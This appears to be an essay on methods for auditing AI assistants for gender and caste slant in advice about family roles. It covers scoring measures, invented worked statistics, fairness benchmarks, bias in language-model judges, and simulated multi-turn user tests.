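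| Risks | Which dangers of following the role, and which dangers of refusing it, the answer names |
| Asking | Whether the assistant asks what the role holder wants |

A response can get different scores on different measures. For example, an assistant might tell a wife that the decision is hers, then list four risks of keeping her job and none of leaving it. The response would score as neutral on action but slanted on risks. Similarly, an assistant that suggests the eldest daughter "share the care with her brother" might still assign her the overnight care and him only the bills.

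A response gets credit for asking a question only if the user hasn't already answered it. If a wife has said that she doesn't want to resign, asking whether she is sure doesn't help her.

Scorers shouldn't know which version they are reading. An auditor can replace names, pronouns and words like "wife" with neutral ones before scoring. Some answers would still reveal the version, for example by mentioning maternity leave, but scorers would have less chance to apply their own expectations.

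### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. An auditor sends contested requests in which a married person says that both families want them at home but they don't want to leave work. Advice to leave work appears in 60 of 200 answers to wives (30%) and 20 of 200 answers to husbands (10%), a gap of 20 percentage points.

To estimate how far chance could have moved that figure, the auditor calculates a 95% interval:

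0.30 − 0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 200) ≈ 0.20 ± 0.076.

The interval runs from about 12 to 28 points, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. With 20 answers to each version, the same percentages would have given an interval from −4 to 44, which is compatible with no gap.

Counting how often paired answers differ would have missed the problem. An answer to a wife and an answer to a husband would differ 34% of the time, but two answers to the same wife would differ 42% of the time, because the model recommends leaving in 30% of its answers to her and not in the other 70%. Changing the spouse's sex would therefore look harmless, even though the model advises the wife to leave three times as often as the husband.

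The calculation also treats the 200 answers as independent. If they all come from one story, we can learn little from them about other stories. With 20 stories and ten answers each, the gap may be large in some stories and absent in others. If the true gap varies between stories with a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval widens to about 8 to 32.

### What a gap of zero can hide

Suppose the auditor sends the same contested requests to three more models and also counts how many of five options each answer keeps open. The options are to keep the job, cut the hours, take leave with a right to return, resign, or put off the decision while the couple tries sharing the housework differently. These figures are invented too:

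| Model | Wives told to leave | Husbands told to leave | Gap | Options kept open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted | 30% | 10% | 20 points | 3.4 of 5 |
| Deferential | 60% | 60% | 0 | 1.5 of 5 |
| Evasive | 5% | 5% | 0 | 1.3 of 5 |
| Helpful | 5% | 5% | 0 | 4.2 of 5 |

The deferential model passes the gap test because it tells everyone to do what their families want. The auditor could catch it from the high percentages, since these users had all said they didn't want to leave.

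The evasive model is harder to detect because only the count of open options distinguishes it from the helpful one. It rarely recommends resigning, but it suggests being patient with the families, explaining how you feel and reassessing in a few months. A wife who follows this advice doesn't learn that she could ask for shorter hours or a leave of absence.

An option should count only if the user could afford it and the answer presents it as something the user could do. People who have faced the decision should help write the list. Okin's argument for consulting young women separately from their elders applies here too. The auditor could also add any sensible option that appears in answers to one sex but not the other.

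The score shouldn't simply rise with the number of options, because a model could then get full marks by pasting the same five into every answer. For endorsed requests, where users like the physiotherapist have already decided, the scorer should instead check that the assistant did what the user asked and mentioned the main drawbacks once.

The auditor should report the gap and the options score separately. Averaging them would let a model that treats women and men differently raise its score by giving everyone long lists.

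### Roles with no mirror image

Some roles have no opposite to compare them with, and even when one exists, the swapped request may be unusual. Replacing "wife" with "husband" produces a request that makes sense, but few families press a husband to give up his job. Families more typically press him to take a better-paid job he doesn't want, so a good test would include both kinds of pressure.

Caste is harder to test for. Suppose a young man writes that his parents want him to follow the family's traditional occupation. That may mean becoming a priest if he is a Brahmin, or cleaning sewers if he is from a Dalit community long forced into sanitation work. The two requests differ by one word, but the same advice to accept the family's wishes would do far more harm to the Dalit man.

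In *Identities are not Interchangeable*, Wang (2025) criticises fairness tests that treat any group as a substitute for any other. One well-known benchmark applied each stereotype, such as "women should not be in the STEM fields", to every group on its list. This produced sentences like "Asians should not be in the STEM fields", which isn't a stereotype anyone holds and may be the reverse of one. Wang argues that anyone who moves a method from one kind of discrimination to another should justify the move, but accepts that some methods, such as comparing wages, can work for many groups.

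For caste, an auditor could compare the same person's contested and endorsed requests. This comparison doesn't require a mirror-image case. The auditor could also use the options score as a minimum standard. If the Dalit man has said he wants to be an electrician, the answer should cover training, funding and how to tell his parents, regardless of what the model would have told a Brahmin.

Broad comparisons can still show where to look. *FairI Tales* (2025) introduced a benchmark for India that covers 85 groups defined by caste, religion, region or tribe. When models gave advice, some groups consistently received more detailed, empathetic and tailored answers than others. Another language model scored the answers, so the result partly depends on what that model rates as good advice for each group.

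### When answers should differ

A test that gives higher scores to identical answers can also mark down good advice. An inter-caste couple may need a warning about violence that a same-caste couple doesn't. In a country where mothers get longer leave than fathers, the correct answer to "How long can I take off after the birth?" depends on which parent is asking.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 were based on treating all groups the same. They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions to measure what those benchmarks miss. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the rest. One question is whether a clothing shop that bans headwear could refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap or a hijab. Under US law, the employer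 generally has to accommodate the hijab but not the cap.

They calculated two scores. Let *R* be the number of questions on which a model correctly distinguishes between the groups, out of 1,000 where it should. Let *W* be the number on which it distinguishes between them although it should treat them alike. Then

difference awareness = *R* / 1,000

contextual awareness = *R* / (*R* + *W*).

A model with 600 correct distinctions and 200 wrong ones would score 0.60 for difference awareness and 0.75 for contextual awareness. A model that ignored group membership would score 0 for difference awareness. A model that always distinguished between groups, and picked the right group whenever there was one, would score 1 for difference awareness but 0.5 for contextual awareness.

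Two of the ten models tested, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B, scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but rarely exceeded 0.75 on either new score. Telling models to be unbiased nearly always lowered their difference awareness. After that instruction, some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation said that neither sex was. An assistant given a similar instruction might stop warning an inter-caste couple about danger.

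Newer models still have trouble. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on the half of the benchmark that involves value judgments. They made each model decide whether the groups should be treated differently before answering. This method gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

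The gain is less impressive than it sounds because many models tended to choose "different" in the first step. Half the questions called for equal treatment, yet Llama 3 8B chose "different" at least 98.9% of the time on every question set. A model that does this will score well on difference awareness but will also draw distinctions it shouldn't. On two of the four sets, giving models the correct first-step answer hardly improved their final answers.

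A role test should therefore include some requests where the identity cue ought to matter and score them separately. A request that calls for a warning about caste violence would belong in this group, but a request for a salary target for the same job would not. Sorting the requests is a value judgment, so auditors should publish their reasons. Wang and colleagues expect people to disagree about their value-based questions, which include affirmative action and cultural appropriation, and let users choose which sets of questions to apply.

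Separate scoring is already useful in training. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning improved answers overall but widened the differences in quality between demographic groups. Rewarding models for treating matched pairs of requests consistently narrowed these differences, and the models still adapted their answers when the demographic information was relevant. This experiment is the closest to the paired training that could reduce inferred roles, but it measured general quality, not whether advice supports a role.

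### Gaps that cancel out

An average gap near zero can also come from large gaps in opposite directions. If a model steers women towards part-time work in one story and men towards it in another, the average may look fair, but a woman who asks about the first situation still gets slanted advice.

Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, looked for this with 434 real questions from Reddit, Quora and the financial news site MarketWatch. The questions covered education, jobs, investment and health, and each had a male and a female version. The four models are now old. The main measure was Shannon entropy, which is higher when a text uses a wider range of words more evenly:

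*H* = −Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) is the share of the text made up by the word *x*. The researchers used it, along with two other measures of vocabulary, as a rough guide to how much information an answer contains.

Answers to women and men were almost equally varied when averaged over each subject. Only one of 48 comparisons was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. The researchers then ran every version of every question 50 times. Depending on the model, subject and measure, between 1% and 38% of individual questions showed a significant gap.

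Chance alone would produce a statistically significant gap between women and men on about 5% of questions, so rates near or below 5% are not evidence of bias. GPT-4 Turbo's rates were all between 1% and 9%. But Llama 3's answers about health showed gaps on 30% to 38% of questions, far too many to be chance, even though its averages for women and men were similar.

Entropy can't show what kind of bias this is, because an answer that recommends nursing in varied language scores higher than one that recommends medicine in plain language. For the role test, the auditor would run the same analysis on the five scores instead, and report the average gap and how much the gap varies between stories beyond what chance would produce.

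Detecting a gap between two versions of a single story takes many runs. If about 20% of answers recommend leaving work, the margin of error on the gap is 16 points with 50 answers to each version and 8 points with 200. An auditor who can't run that many for every story could run each story a few times, then retest the ones with large gaps using only fresh answers. Including the first answers would exaggerate the gaps, because the auditor would have picked those stories for their extreme results.

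### Language models as judges

Most auditors use a language model as the judge because they have thousands of answers to score. If the model has learned to associate daughters with looking after parents, it may not flag an answer that gives a daughter all the care. The auditors would then miss the slant they are testing for.

Prabhune and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge which answer in each pair contained more information. It picked a winner in 93% to 100% of pairs, usually the answer to the man. The paper's abstract relies on these verdicts to claim that most questions showed substantial differences. However, the man's answer always came first, and judges often favour an answer because of its position. The judge also saw only one pair per question, and random variation would have made the two answers differ even if the model that wrote them had ignored gender.

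Evidence on whether LLM judges are biased by gender is mixed. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for twelve kinds of bias, including gender and race, and found that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several of them. *BiasScope* (2026) includes a preference for answers that match gender stereotypes in its initial list of biases to look for, but being on that list doesn't show that judges have this preference.

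*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that labelling a text's author as a man or a woman had no systematic effect on AI judges' verdicts. The author's age did affect them, but the judges almost never mentioned it in their explanations. Asking a judge to explain its score is therefore a poor way to check for bias. The gender result is only partly reassuring, because a judge whose verdicts don't depend on the author's gender can still treat a text that sends a woman home as normal.

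Two judges may also disagree. In the audit by Jeripity Venkata, the two judges' individualism scores had a correlation of 0.575, so one judge's scores account for only about a third of the variation in the other's. Averaging the two judges' scores reduces random error but not any bias they share.

An auditor can test for the shared bias by taking an answer that tells a wife to do all the housework and changing every gendered word so that it tells a husband to do it. The judge then scores the burden in both versions. The scores should match because the work is the same. The judge should also answer narrow questions, such as "Does the answer mention lost pension contributions?", because these leave less room for opinion than "Is this good advice for her?" People from the groups in the stories should score a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts.

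### Why agreement with a survey is the wrong target

Some auditors avoid judging advice by comparing it with public opinion, as Jeripity Venkata did. Even with the right survey questions, that comparison would measure how closely the advice conforms to public opinion.

Suppose people in a country score 2 on average, on a scale from 1 (family first) to 5 (individual first). By this standard, the best advice for a wife there also scores 2, whether she wants to keep her job or leave it. An assistant that helped a wife keep a job she didn't want to leave would count as misaligned.

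Surveys are more useful for checking facts. If an assistant warns a user that most people in her country would disapprove of her plan, an auditor can check that claim against survey data.

### Does the model notice who does the work?

An assistant that doesn't notice an unequal burden can't warn anyone about it. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (July 2026), which includes the story of Anika's New Year family meeting, offers a way to test whether an assistant notices, without using a judge. It argues that using one model to judge another's moral sensitivity assumes the ability being measured.

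The researchers asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short stories. They then added something irrelevant, such as an unrelated anecdote, extra details or an old chat, and asked again. A separate program converted the features into numbers that represent their meaning and measured how similar each model's two lists were. A model that has understood the story should produce much the same list both times.

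Average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 on a scale where 1 means identical. Lists for unrelated stories scored between 0.57 and 0.69, so the models were mostly tracking the same features despite the distractions. In several conditions, a much weaker model scored about as low as the unrelated stories, which shows that the measure can detect failure.

This tests whether models ignore what doesn't matter, while a role test also needs to know whether they notice what does. An auditor could adapt the method by writing Anika's story in three versions:

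- Women and men in the family share the care equally.
- The same few women do nearly all of it.
- The same few men do nearly all of it.

The second and third lists should include the unequal burden, but the first shouldn't. If a model mentions the burden only when it falls on men, it probably treats care by women as normal. Changing the family's city should not change any of the lists.

For this purpose, the auditor should search the lists for the unequal burden itself instead of relying on overall similarity. The published measure matches each feature with its closest counterpart and averages the scores, so it can hide the one omission that matters. Suppose a model lists ten features, and nine match perfectly in the other version. If the tenth is the unequal burden and its closest counterpart scores only 0.5, the average is still 0.95.

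Generic answers can also produce a high similarity score. The researchers acknowledge that a model would look perfectly stable if it listed "fairness, respect and family harmony" for every story. A model may also list the burden correctly and still advise a daughter to accept it, so the auditor also needs the burden score from the advice.

### Wishes that emerge during a conversation

All the requests so far are single messages, but real users often explain what they want only after a few exchanges. *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants in such conversations. A language model plays a user from one of 58 groups in East and Southeast Asia and reveals information gradually, over three to five stages. The assistant sees only the conversation. A judge also sees a hidden file that describes the user, what a successful answer would include, and which taboos and dangers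 it should avoid.

The researchers tested 18 assistants in 14,610 conversations each. GPT-5 mini scored highest for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, averaging 4.28 out of 5. Its scores for male and female users differed by only 0.011 points, but the gap between the groups it served best and worst was 0.165 points. Tamil Hindu and Indian Muslim users in Southeast Asia were among the groups with lower scores.

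GPT-5 mini also played the users and judged the conversations, which may have helped it. Tan and colleagues compared its ratings with those of 42 human annotators. It came within one point of their combined rating 90.1% of the time, while pairs of annotators came within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. A combined rating is less erratic than an individual one and therefore easier to match, so the higher figure doesn't show that GPT-5 mini is a better judge than a person. The comparison also used conversations in which the assistant had seen the hidden file, which makes it weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy in the actual test.

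The hidden files reward cultural competence, which can include deference to a role. In one published conversation, a young woman in Singapore has to arrange rites for the seventh day after her mother's death while working night shifts. A good answer gives her a short schedule and suggests which parts relatives could take over. Recommending that she skip the rites counts as a serious failure. That makes sense for her because she wants to hold them. But if the same file described a daughter who didn't want to, an assistant would lose marks for supporting her decision to skip them.

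The method would suit a role test better if the hidden file contained the user's own wish. Two simulated wives could open with the same message, saying that both families expect them to stop work and asking what to do. One wants to keep her job and the other wants to leave it, but each says so only if the assistant asks, or in her third message if it doesn't. The auditor would then calculate

responsiveness = share of wives who want to leave and get help leaving − share of wives who want to stay and get advice to leave.

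An assistant that helps 85% of the first group to leave and advises 5% of the second group to do so scores 80 points. One that bases its advice only on the opening message treats both groups alike and scores about zero. The auditor could compare these scores for wives and husbands, and record how many assistants asked questions before giving advice.

Later messages could add pressure. The wife who wants to stay in her job might write that her mother-in-law has stopped speaking to her. This is a reason to discuss how to handle the quarrel, but the assistant shouldn't start recommending that she resign, because her wish hasn't changed.

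A language model playing the wife may state her wish more clearly than a real user, who may be unsure of it or unwilling to type it on a shared phone. The auditor could run a few hundred conversations in which women who have faced the decision play the wife. If assistants respond much worse to these women than to the model, the simulation is too easy.
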